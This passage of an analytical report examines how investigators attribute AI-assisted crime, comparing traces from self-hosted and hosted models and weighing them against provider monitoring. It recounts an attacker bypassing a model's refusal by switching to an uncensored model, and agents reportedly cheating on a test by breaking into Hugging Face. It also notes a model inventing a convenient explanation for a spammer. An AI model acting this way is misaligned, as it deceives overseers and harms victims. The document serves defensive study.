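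The records could be detailed even when they included no conversation. For the French-speaking operator, Talos had only the agent's instructions and settings, the tools, and their output. The settings pre-approved 121 types of command, including some that tested whether stolen credentials still worked. A progress file showed that the software had reached line 18,222,511 of its target list.

The same records can also mislead. The bulk emailer had sets of addresses named after other companies, and the model at first warned that those companies' customers had never agreed to the emails. When the emailer claimed that everyone on the lists was a former user of the emailer's own site, the model accepted this. It also suggested that the names were just internal labels, which the emailer had not said and the data contradicted. Someone reading only that part of the transcript could mistake this suggestion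 for a fact about the business.

The emailer's transcript also contains a series of messages promoting a mobile game. Talos points out that the transcript proves the model wrote them, but not that anyone sent them. In the Turkish-speaking miner's case, AI sessions and mining software came from the same operator's servers, and payment records from the mining service show that mining took place. But none of the recovered conversations shows the AI helping with the mining, so finding the files together doesn't prove that the AI built the operation.

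Some of the people in the collection may not be offenders. One had a private agreement with a company that paid for reports of security flaws, and the agent's instructions listed which systems were off limits. Talos considers this person a legitimate researcher. It is less sure about the Portuguese-speaking tester, who seemed to have real clients but also tested passwords on a server that the tester said did not belong to the target.

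### Which of these traces would a local model leave?

Most of the operators in these cases used hosted models, but programs on the user's own computer write the prompt logs. Those programs include Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, which can all work with a local model, as described earlier. Talos, however, introduces prompt logs as something that cloud-based models leave behind. The table separates the records by where they came from.

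| Record | Where it came from | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| VoidLink's helper files | The TRAE editor | Should still appear, if the editor can use the model |
| VoidLink's work plans and the FortiGate attack plans | A model's output, saved as ordinary files | Would still appear |
| Saved prompts and task results | The agent program | Would still appear |
| Commands approved in advance | The agent program's settings | Would still appear |
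| An agent's personality, memories and diary | OpenClaw and similar frameworks | Would still appear |
| Stolen data and hacking tools | The attack itself | Would still appear |
| Account, payment and the company's copy of the prompts | The AI company | Would not exist |

The Spanish-speaking attacker's case comes closest to a real test of this. The attacker set up an OpenClaw agent with a permanent criminal persona and asked it to find weaknesses in an app inside Telegram. The model refused. After trying for a long time to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual safeguards, and the work went ahead quickly.

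The agent's files let Talos trace activity both before and after the switch to the new model. They included later prompts, the agent's reports on the flaws it had exploited, and an operational diary describing actions against victims. The original model's provider might have seen the refused requests, but it would not have seen those sent to the new model.

This is only one case, and Talos doesn't say whether the uncensored model ran on the attacker's own hardware or through another online service. Still, the result fits how OpenClaw works, because the framework writes these files, not the model. Elsewhere, Talos notes that local uncensored models have no provider safeguards at all.

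Investigators may never see a record even if it exists on a disk. Researchers could read the FortiGate and VoidLink files because the operators had put them on servers open to the web. Someone who runs both the agent and the model on a home computer would create many of the same files, but strangers normally couldn't see them. A person who types into llama.cpp in a terminal, without an agent, may create hardly any. The cases show that moving to a local model need not remove the client's records, but they don't show that investigators would find those records as often.

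### Methods without names

The AI cases reveal far more about how the offenders worked than the older ones did. Harvard's network records showed that Kim had used Tor, but not what he wrote. The FortiGate server contained the attacker's plans, prompts and tools, as well as records of failures and opinions of the victims. But all four older cases ended with a named suspect, while the reports on VoidLink, the FortiGate campaign and nearly all of the Talos cases describe only the offender's language, skill level and likely motive.

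An offender's language does little to identify them when millions of people speak it, as with Turkish and French. Talos infers from informal Turkish that the miner spoke Turkish, but has less confidence that the person was in Turkey. It has only medium confidence that the credential thief spoke French, even though the thief's notes were in French.

The few better leads in the AI cases are old-fashioned ones that don't depend on which model the offender used, or on whether the offender used AI at all. In the bulk emailer's case, Talos linked the operation to a company through the registration record of its web address, and forum complaints about the same site went back to 2009. File paths in the Russian-speaking fraudster's records contained a username. The miner received payments in a cryptocurrency wallet, and the server in The DFIR Report's case exposed the operator's public Telegram names.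 An investigator could search for these identifiers on other sites, as the FBI did with "altoid".

The AI cases lack names partly because security companies investigated them. In the earlier cases, the FBI could order Stack Overflow to hand over an old account name, and Harvard could check its own network, but Check Point, AWS and Talos can't subpoena Telegram or an internet provider. Security companies also investigate mainly to help defenders, who need to know how an attack works more than who carried it out. If the police took up the FortiGate case, the commercial AI accounts would be an obvious place to start. With a self-hosted model, they would have to rely on the server rental, the network addresses and any reused names.

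Time may be another reason. Cazes's mistake took more than two and a half years to lead to a raid. The AI cases were all less than a year old in December 2026, so some of these operators may yet be identified from evidence that somebody already has.

In the cases before AI, investigators could also prompt suspects to act. They asked Roberts to look at some messages and took AlphaBay offline, then watched who responded. This was possible because a market needs staff, customers and a working website. After AlphaBay closed, many of its users moved to Hansa, a rival market where police could also watch them because Dutch police had secretly taken it over. Someone who uses a local model alone gives investigators no similar opportunity, though they might still find one if the person sells stolen data, recruits partners or controls the agent through a messaging service.

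The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the newer cases. The older ones come from court papers, which name a suspect because prosecutors charged someone, whereas a security company can publish a report without knowing who the attacker is. Many of the older cases would have had no named suspect either if they had been taken from security companies' reports of the same period. These cases therefore don't show that AI has made offenders harder to identify.

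### The offenders nobody sees

All the known cases also involve a mistake. This creates a selection effect, a distortion in which the way cases are discovered determines what the known cases look like. Investigators know about VoidLink's rapid development because its developer left a folder open. Check Point acknowledges the problem, asking how many other advanced malware programs people have built with AI without leaving such files.

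Known cases therefore can't show how often offenders are caught. Suppose researchers find 20 exposed servers in a year. Half of the people running such attacks made this mistake if there were 40 of them, but only one in 200 did if there were 4,000. For the same reason, a list of famous arrests can't show how much the risk of capture deters anyone.

Comparing separate searches would help a little in estimating how many servers were exposed. Suppose one team finds 40 exposed servers, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all exposed servers, there were about 100 in total. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to look in the same places, and it gives no information about offenders who never exposed a server.

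The selection effect also skews the picture of the typical offender. The FortiGate attacker had limited skills and stored everything unencrypted on a public server. Careless people are more likely to appear in reports like these, so we can't safely conclude that most criminals who use AI are unskilled. VoidLink's developer was evidently capable but was exposed by files that the editor had created automatically.

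Talos's finding that safeguards did little to stop the operators it studied has a similar weakness. Someone who gave up after the first refusal, or whose account the AI company closed on the first day, would leave only a short log, which Talos would be less likely to collect or write about. The collection contains clear examples of safeguards failing, but we can't use it to estimate how often they fail.

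For self-hosted models, the most important distortion probably comes from where people look. AI companies can report misuse only on their own services, and Talos concentrated on programs that people mostly use with hosted models. Neither source would include an offender with a local model and a closed home computer. The small number of known cases with local models is therefore poor evidence that such cases are rare.

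To measure how often offenders are identified, researchers would have to choose the attacks before knowing which attackers had made mistakes. For instance, they could take every break-in that an insurer's customers reported in one year and check three years later how many had led to a named suspect. In most cases, they would still not know whether the attacker had used a local model, a hosted one or none.

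## Do these traces prove who did what?

After identifying a suspect, a prosecutor has to connect that person to a particular act with evidence that a court will accept. With a self-hosted model, making that connection usually takes five steps.

| Step to prove | Typical evidence | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The model was on the machine | A weights file with a known hash | Somebody else put it there |
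| Someone ran it | A log entry for loading the model | A wrong clock, or a log that doesn't name the model |
| It produced this output | A saved chat with the same wording | Pasted or edited text |
| The suspect asked for it | Logins and other activity at the same time | A shared computer, a stolen password or remote control |
| The suspect meant it | Standing instructions, approved commands, use of the result | An innocent purpose, or an agent that went beyond its instructions |

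If an examiner were 95% sure of each of the five steps, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the examiner were only 60% sure of the fourth step, that chance would fall to about 49%. Courts don't calculate guilt this way, but this example shows why a perfect hash match adds little when nobody knows who was typing.

### Who was typing, and what they meant

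Suppose police trace the fraudulent bank email to a laptop that two flatmates share. The prompt is in a saved chat from 00:04, but both flatmates know the password. Other activity from the same few minutes can help show who typed it. If someone logged in to one flatmate's online bank at 00:02, using a code sent to that flatmate's phone, that flatmate probably typed the prompt.

This argument depends on the laptop's clock. If the bank recorded the login at 01:02, the clock was an hour slow, and the suspect's alibi for midnight is irrelevant. Windows normally logs changes to the system time, so an examiner can also check whether someone changed the clock.

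A suspect may admit that the machine was involved but blame an intruder. In 2003, a British jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. He accepted that the attack had come from his computer but said that hackers had taken control of it. The prosecution's expert found no trace of the software he said they had used, but the defence argued that it could have erased itself. Investigators should therefore record what they searched for and did not find, including malware, remote-access programs and model servers open to the internet. An exposed Ollama server would make this defence much stronger.

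Proving intent is a separate problem when an agent carried out the break-in. Under the main US hacking law, prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission. If someone asks an agent to test their own website and it also breaks into the hosting company, the transcript may prove that the break-in happened and that the user started the session, but not that the user intended the break-in. A user who denies intending it could be telling the truth, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

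The user's later actions are often better evidence of intent. Someone who read the result, kept the stolen files and gave the agent another target would find it hard to claim that the first break-in was an accident.

### Planted clues: Olympic Destroyer

People can also plant evidence that points to the wrong person. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It affected the Wi-Fi and the official website, and some visitors could not print their tickets. Security companies soon found similarities to malware from North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

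The best match seemed to be with Lazarus, a North Korean group. When Microsoft's programming tools build a Windows program, they add a block of data, called the Rich header, that describes the tools the programmer used. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header in one Olympic Destroyer file was identical to one from earlier Lazarus malware.

They then found that the header described tools from the late 1990s, but the rest of the program had features of a much later version. Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus file to frame the group. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

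The exact match was misleading here because anyone with a copy of the Lazarus malware could reproduce it. Many traces of local models are even easier to fake. A chat file is plain text, a server's operator can choose the model's name, and a ComfyUI workflow can be copied from one image to another. The hash of a weights file proves which model is present, but anyone can download the same file.

Kaspersky's method still works for these traces. An examiner can check whether a chat supposedly written in March names a model released in June, or uses a file format that the installed software did not yet support. Records held by someone else, such as those on a victim's mail server, are harder for a forger to change. A file without contradictions may still be forged, since a careful forger would avoid them.

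### United States v. Anderegg

The best-documented prosecution over images made on a suspect's own computer is that of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin. Prosecutors provided the account of the evidence, and no jury had tested it when an appeals court ruled on part of the case in August 2026.

The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). The report went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such tips to the police.

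According to the Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), police then obtained the account's contents with a warrant. The user had told a 15-year-old that he made the images by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, and had mentioned elsewhere that he lived in Wisconsin with his wife and child. Information from Instagram led to an internet account in Anderegg's name at his home, which police searched in February 2024.

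Prosecutors say they have evidence for all five steps. Investigators found Stable Diffusion on Anderegg's personal laptop, along with a graphical interface for it and add-ons that other users had made for generating genitals. The laptop also held more than 13,000 AI-generated images. Prosecutors say hundreds or perhaps thousands of these were sexual images of children. The laptop was in his home office, the seized devices contained evidence linking him to the Instagram account, and he told officers he was familiar with Stable Diffusion.

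The prompts are the most important evidence of intent. Prosecutors say they were explicit and very specific, and that some were negative prompts (instructions about what to leave out) meant to keep adults out of the images. If a jury accepts that, it would be hard to argue that the model produced images of children by accident. The brief does not specify whether the prompts came from the image files or a separate record, which affects how firmly an examiner can connect each prompt to an image.

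The laptop evidence came last. The Justice Department told the court that Anderegg "was only caught because Instagram detected and reported" messages from a single day. It also said that encrypted messaging could have hidden those messages, and that new safeguards would not stop people from running older models locally.

### The rulings on private possession

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child under 16. They concede that the images in the charges don't depict any real child. The district court dismissed the possession charge and left the other three in place.

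The dispute depended on older Supreme Court decisions, which the appeals court discusses in its full opinion (Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a ban on possessing sexual images of real children, because the ban protected the children in them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban that covered computer-generated images even when they were not obscene, partly because making them had harmed no child.

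Congress responded in 2003 with the law that prosecutors used against Anderegg. It covers only obscene images, but it applies even if the child depicted does not exist. None of the earlier cases exactly matched his alleged images, which were obscene, involved no real child and were in his home.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's case involved interstate commerce. It planned to prove at trial that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only images of adults, but the court found that *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

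Prosecutors then gave four reasons for treating generated images like images of real children. They argued that offenders could use generated images to groom children, that such images might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a real child was abused. The court found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. On 25 August 2026, the court upheld the dismissal but expressed misgivings about applying such an old decision to current technology.

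Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking for guidance from the Supreme Court. They pointed to research finding hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image models. They wrote that the reasoning in *Osborne* might become relevant if demand for generated images increased demand for real ones as training material. The record in this case was not enough to decide that.

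Under the ruling, finding such images on a home computer is not enough for a federal possession conviction in the three states this court covers (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) if no real child is involved. Prosecutors need evidence that the suspect produced or distributed the images. Traces connecting an image to a model, a prompt and a time could therefore decide a case where the image alone might previously have been enough.

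Generation records could also help the defence. A complete workflow that starts from text alone is evidence that an image is not a photograph of a real child. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision did not extend its protection to altered photographs of real children, so a workflow that starts from a real child's photograph is much worse for the suspect. The two judges also cited a warning that offenders may make photographs of real abuse look computer-generated, so an examiner should check that a saved workflow can reproduce the image before accepting it.

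The charges of production, distribution and sending material to a minor remained after the appeal. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) joined the two judges in calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

In a later British case, a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison in October 2024. He had used Daz 3D, a desktop program for creating 3D characters that had an AI function, to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, and had sold some of them. Police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer. His case is weaker evidence about self-hosted models because Daz 3D is not mainly a generative model. But in both cases, investigators got their first lead from the suspect's contact with other people, not from the software.

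### When the model itself is the offence

In Britain, possessing indecent computer-made images of children that look like photographs was already a crime, even at home. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence covering the tools. It makes it illegal in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

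This leaves prosecutors with much less to prove. If police find such a model on a laptop, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone ran it or that it produced an image, so the case could still succeed even if the image folder had been deleted. They would still have to show that the suspect possessed the model and that somebody had made or adapted it for this purpose.

The purpose could be hard to prove. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion can probably produce illegal images, but its developer did not make it for that. An add-on trained specifically to produce them would fit the wording much better. The description on a download page, the training images or the suspect's searches could help show what the add-on was for. The hash could then show that the file on the laptop was the one described on the page.

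Once prosecutors have proved those points, suspects have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. Another defence covers people who received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover investigating crime and certain work by the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A website that stores a user's model without knowing what it is commits no offence if it removes the model promptly on finding out.

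The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective. The Act became law on 29 April, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. Most of the rest, including section 72, needs further regulations to bring it into force. Before relying on the offence, investigators should check whether ministers have since set a start date, and whether the suspect still had the model after that date.

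The new offence is limited to child abuse images, so it would not cover possessing a model that someone has adapted to write fraudulent bank emails.

### The Daubert test

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the judge considers whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has passed peer review and whether specialists generally accept it, though no single factor is decisive. The main requirements are now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the testimony to help the jury, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than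 not meets these requirements.

Murtuza argues that the tests of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp help to meet the *Daubert* factors because they are repeatable and give numerical results. They are a good start, but even a perfect score on ten prompts per set-up can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. A method with a 26% chance of missing each prompt would still recover all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The small sample matters less for a program that always writes the same file than for methods affected by chance, such as recovering fragments from free disk space.

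A recovery rate measures how often a tool finds a chat that exists. It doesn't measure how often the tool reports a chat that never existed or assigns a message to the wrong person, which are the errors that worry a defendant most. An expert should test for both on the same version of the program that was on the seized machine.

The test is easier to pass for a readable chat file than for a claim about which model wrote an email. An expert presenting the file mainly has to explain where it was found and how the program creates it. To attribute the email to a model, the expert needs error rates on similar texts, including texts from models the tool was not trained on.

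### Proposed Rule 707 and recovered chats

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but someone might offer an AI system's conclusion without an expert. For example, a police officer could present a facial recognition match while knowing nothing about how the software works. The 2025 version of the proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would extend Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

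The rule is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the federal judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for public comment, with the Justice Department opposed, and comments closed in February 2026. Furman (2026) reported on 17 May, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, that the committee was not yet recommending action and would keep studying a revised draft.

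The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, because most commenters thought the original term too broad. It would require notice to the other side and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* places the event in October and says it would also examine whether the rule is necessary. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

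Murtuza suggests that the proposed rule makes it more important to show how a recovered AI response was generated, using the program's settings and the model's details. This is true of some evidence from a local model, but not of most chat logs. Whether it applies depends on what the prosecutor wants the text to prove.

| Evidence | Offered to prove | Main question | Would Rule 707 matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
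| A saved prompt | The suspect asked for a bank email | Is it genuine, and who typed it? | No |
| The model's saved reply | The suspect received that text | Is it genuine? | Probably not |
| A server log entry | A request arrived at 21:15 | Did the program record it accurately? | Probably not |
| A saved reply stating that a file contains stolen records | The records were stolen | Is the model's conclusion reliable? | Yes, without an expert |
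| An answer from a revived session | What the suspect said earlier | Is the new answer reliable? | Yes, without an expert |
| A detector's result | A particular model wrote the email | Is the detector reliable? | Yes, without an expert |

A prompt is a person's own words, so once prosecutors prove that the defendant typed it, US rules generally let them use it against the defendant, as they could use a letter. The model's reply can be useful even if everything in it is false, because prosecutors don't need the jury to believe it. For example, a fraudulent email that invents a security problem at a bank is still evidence of fraud.

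The same reply needs different treatment if the prosecutor uses it to prove that what it says is true. Suppose the suspect gave the model a spreadsheet, and the model replied that the names came from a stolen customer list. The model might have guessed, so an investigator should compare the spreadsheet with the bank's records instead of relying on the reply.

A party can already authenticate ordinary logs in court under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that made them and showing that it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the evidence committee that criticised this rule for confusing authenticity with reliability. The memo also cautioned that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence, presumably including an Ollama log.

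### Warrants and private prompts

Even reliable evidence may be unusable if investigators had no right to search for it. In the United States, a warrant must describe what officers may look for, and they need good reason to believe they will find it. Midpage's *United States v. Tyson* (2025) describes a warrant that let police search a registered sex offender's devices for child abuse images, although their grounds were for investigating his failure to register a social media account. The defence can argue for excluding evidence found under such a warrant, but US courts often admit it if officers relied in good faith on a judge's approval.

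Model records are harder to describe in a warrant. A warrant for "messages between the suspect and others" might not clearly cover a conversation with a program. In the bank email case, officers could ask for prompts, replies, model files, agent transcripts and server logs that relate to the fraud and date from a particular period. They should also ask for permission to copy the computer's memory if the machine may be running.

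People often tell a model things they would not put in an email. Murtuza warns that investigators may find medical, financial or business secrets in a prompt history, and says they should stay within the scope of the warrant. US officers can sometimes seize evidence of another crime that they find in plain view during a lawful search. But searching every saved chat could expose someone's whole private life. It is safer to search first by date and by terms related to the fraud, and to get a second warrant before looking for evidence of anything else.

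Local records can have stronger legal protection than records held by a company. In an order published by the Idaho courts (2025), a judge held that a defendant had given up any privacy interest in records that police had subpoenaed from Amazon and Apple. Police usually need a warrant to search files on a suspect's own laptop. The difference is smaller for chats with a hosted model, because OpenAI also asks US police for a warrant before disclosing prompts and outputs.

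### Locked and encrypted devices

Police with a warrant to seize a laptop may still be unable to read it if the disk is encrypted. This is why agents had to seize Ross Ulbricht's laptop while it was open. Murtuza's study assumes that investigators have lawful access and that the suspect has not used full-disk encryption, so it doesn't show how often investigators could read these files in practice.

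US courts disagree about when police can make a suspect unlock a device. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and a court may treat unlocking as testimony because it reveals that the person controls the device. *D.C.Cir.: Compelling defendant to unlock his phone was a 5A testimonial act* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took this view. In 2024, another federal appeals court had ruled the opposite way in the case of a man whose thumb police used to unlock his phone. Investigators with a valid warrant for a prompt history may therefore still be unable to force the suspect to unlock the device that holds it.

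With the necessary permission, British police can order someone to provide a password or a readable copy of the data. Refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the new Act also lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material. Refusal would be an offence of obstruction. A conviction for refusing proves only that the person refused, and a suspect who expects a much longer sentence for what is on the disk may choose to refuse.

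## Can later attribution do the work of provider monitoring?

A trial can establish who sent fraudulent emails, but by then the victims have received them. A company that hosts a model can sometimes act sooner. Monitoring lets the company notice misuse, interrupt it, identify the user, help prove the case, learn about methods across many users, and deter people from trying. Later evidence can replace some of these uses much better than others. How much is lost through self-hosting also depends on how well provider monitoring works.

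### What providers have caught

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so it banned more than 832 in total. Its newest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These range from Russian espionage to a network of deceptive dating apps, and the company describes them as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse.

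OpenAI has recently published several reports on single cases. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. The table shows how some of these investigations began.

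| Operation | Reported by | What started the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scam group in Cambodia | OpenAI | A lead from WhatsApp |
| Supposed think tank in Israel | OpenAI | AI-generated social media posts |
| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group |
| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | Anthropic | A tip from OpenAI |
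| Election manipulation platform in Malaysia | Anthropic | The company's own detection systems |
| Grant application for research on a dangerous virus | Anthropic | A classifier that blocked a request |

Three of the six began with a tip from another organisation. Outsiders could give a similar tip about a self-hosted model, because scam messages look much the same wherever the model ran. But after WhatsApp's tip, OpenAI could search its own records for the accounts behind the scams. With a self-hosted model, police would have only the messages and whatever WhatsApp knew about the senders.

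Prompts can also reveal parts of an operation that never become public. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that worked through a fake research centre. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5 for reach. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's output was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A detector of AI text would therefore probably have found little. But according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, so OpenAI could read their own description of their work.

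Some users reveal who they are in their prompts. The people behind three Iranian accounts in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions and jobs. Anthropic also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. With a local model, remarks like these would stay on the users' own machines.

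Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of break-ins as well as Google's records of Gemini use. In May, Google announced that it had found an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. It believes someone developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely, and that the discovery may have prevented this. Defenders could make this kind of discovery without seeing any prompts, so they could also make it when the attacker uses a self-hosted model.

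### Where monitoring falls short

Stolen API keys are a serious weakness in provider monitoring because the account belongs to an innocent customer, so the provider has the attacker's prompts under someone else's name. According to Anthropic, hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one organisation and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

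Bans may not last either. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism genetically to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform used a zero data retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models.

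Some misuse also looks harmless when each message is read alone. The dating app company presented AI characters as real people, and over two weeks in April 2026 more than 4,700 of them talked with at least 25,000 users. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and only someone who knew how the apps were advertised could recognize the deception.

Misuse can go on for months before a company stops it. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted from December onwards, so this one apparently continued for at least 11 weeks after 11 September. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, but few real people seem to have read them.

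The public may hear about a case much later than the company does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, traces an attempt to copy its models' reasoning back to the first week of July, about 12 weeks earlier. OpenAI may have acted long before publishing the report.

In the most worrying case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

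The companies don't estimate how much misuse they miss, and doing so from their own records would be hard. A person who moves to a self-hosted model therefore escapes a chance of detection. That chance may be large or small, depending on how they would have behaved on a hosted model.

### What later evidence can replace

| Task | With a hosted model | With a self-hosted model | Can later evidence replace it? |
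|---|---|---|---|
| Notice misuse | Classifiers check prompts, sometimes before any harm | Victims, banks and online platforms notice the results | Partly, but later |
| Interrupt it | The company refuses a request or closes an account | Police seize the machine, or a hosting firm shuts it down | Not for the first harm; partly for a long campaign |
| Identify the user | Account, payment, network address and remarks in prompts | The offender's mistakes and other companies' records | Partly |
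| Prove the case | The company supplies prompts and outputs | The user's disk, memory and agent transcripts | Mostly, if investigators get the machine |
| Learn about methods | The company compares many accounts | Researchers study exposed servers, decoys and seized machines | Partly, from a skewed sample |
| Deter | Users risk their accounts and possibly prosecution | Users risk prosecution | Only weakly |

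Later evidence is most useful for proving a case. A seized computer may hold the stolen files, the commands the user approved and the results of each attack, while a provider may have only what passed through its model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then has to rely on public sources and other companies.

Interrupting misuse is much harder. Suppose the bank fraudster sends 1,000 emails a day, each to a different person. If a provider closes the account after three days, 3,000 people have received one. If the fraudster uses a local model and police need 90 days to find and arrest them, 90,000 people have. Mail services and banks can block some of the emails in the meantime, but nobody can stop the model from writing them. The provider's advantage is smaller if the fraudster opens another account the next day.

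A provider can study attackers' methods across many accounts, but a seized machine can show one attacker's methods in more detail. Anthropic concluded from its 832 accounts that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Forensic researchers would need comparable records from hundreds of machines to do the same. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people may use different models at different stages, so one company may see only part of an operation. An agent's transcripts on a seized machine could show how all of the models were used.

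When someone uses both a provider's model and a self-hosted one, the provider's records cover only part of the activity. One military researcher in China used Claude to build software for choosing targets to jam or attack, then connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could learn that the self-hosted model existed, but its records wouldn't show what the researcher asked that model.

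### The arithmetic of deterrence

The risk of punishment for a particular act is a product of chances:

chance of punishment = chance that someone notices × chance of attribution, if noticed × chance of proof, if attributed

Suppose that victims or others notice 30% of acts, investigators attribute 20% of those to a person, and prosecutors prove 50% of those cases. Then 3% of acts end in punishment (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03). Out of 1,000 acts, 300 are noticed, 60 are attributed to a person and 30 are punished. These numbers are illustrative, but they show which improvements would help most.

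| Improvement | Acts punished |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Prosecutors prove every attributed case | 6% |
| Victims or others notice every act | 10% |
| Investigators attribute every noticed act | 15% |

Better ways of recovering deleted chats would mainly improve the chance of proving a case, because police usually need a suspect before they have a disk to examine. In this example, perfect recovery could at most double the rate of punishment, and finding more suspects would help much more.

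The figures are also for single acts. Someone who commits 20 acts, each with an independent 3% chance of punishment, has about a 46% chance of being punished at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). The true figure would be lower for a careful offender, who is likely to be careful every time, and higher for a careless one.

Real rates may be lower than 3%. The best-known American estimate, made by the think tank Third Way in 2018, is that about three in every 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. Third Way suggested that the rate was closer to five in 10,000 if unreported incidents were included. At the higher rate, the 859,532 reports that the FBI's complaint centre received in 2024 would lead to about 2,600 arrests. One arrest can account for many incidents, so an offender's risk of arrest is greater than these rates suggest. The estimate is also old and doesn't separate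 crimes that involved AI, so it is only a rough guide to the risk for someone who misuses a self-hosted model.

Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. If the likelihood is this low, longer sentences for AI-assisted crime probably won't deter much of it.

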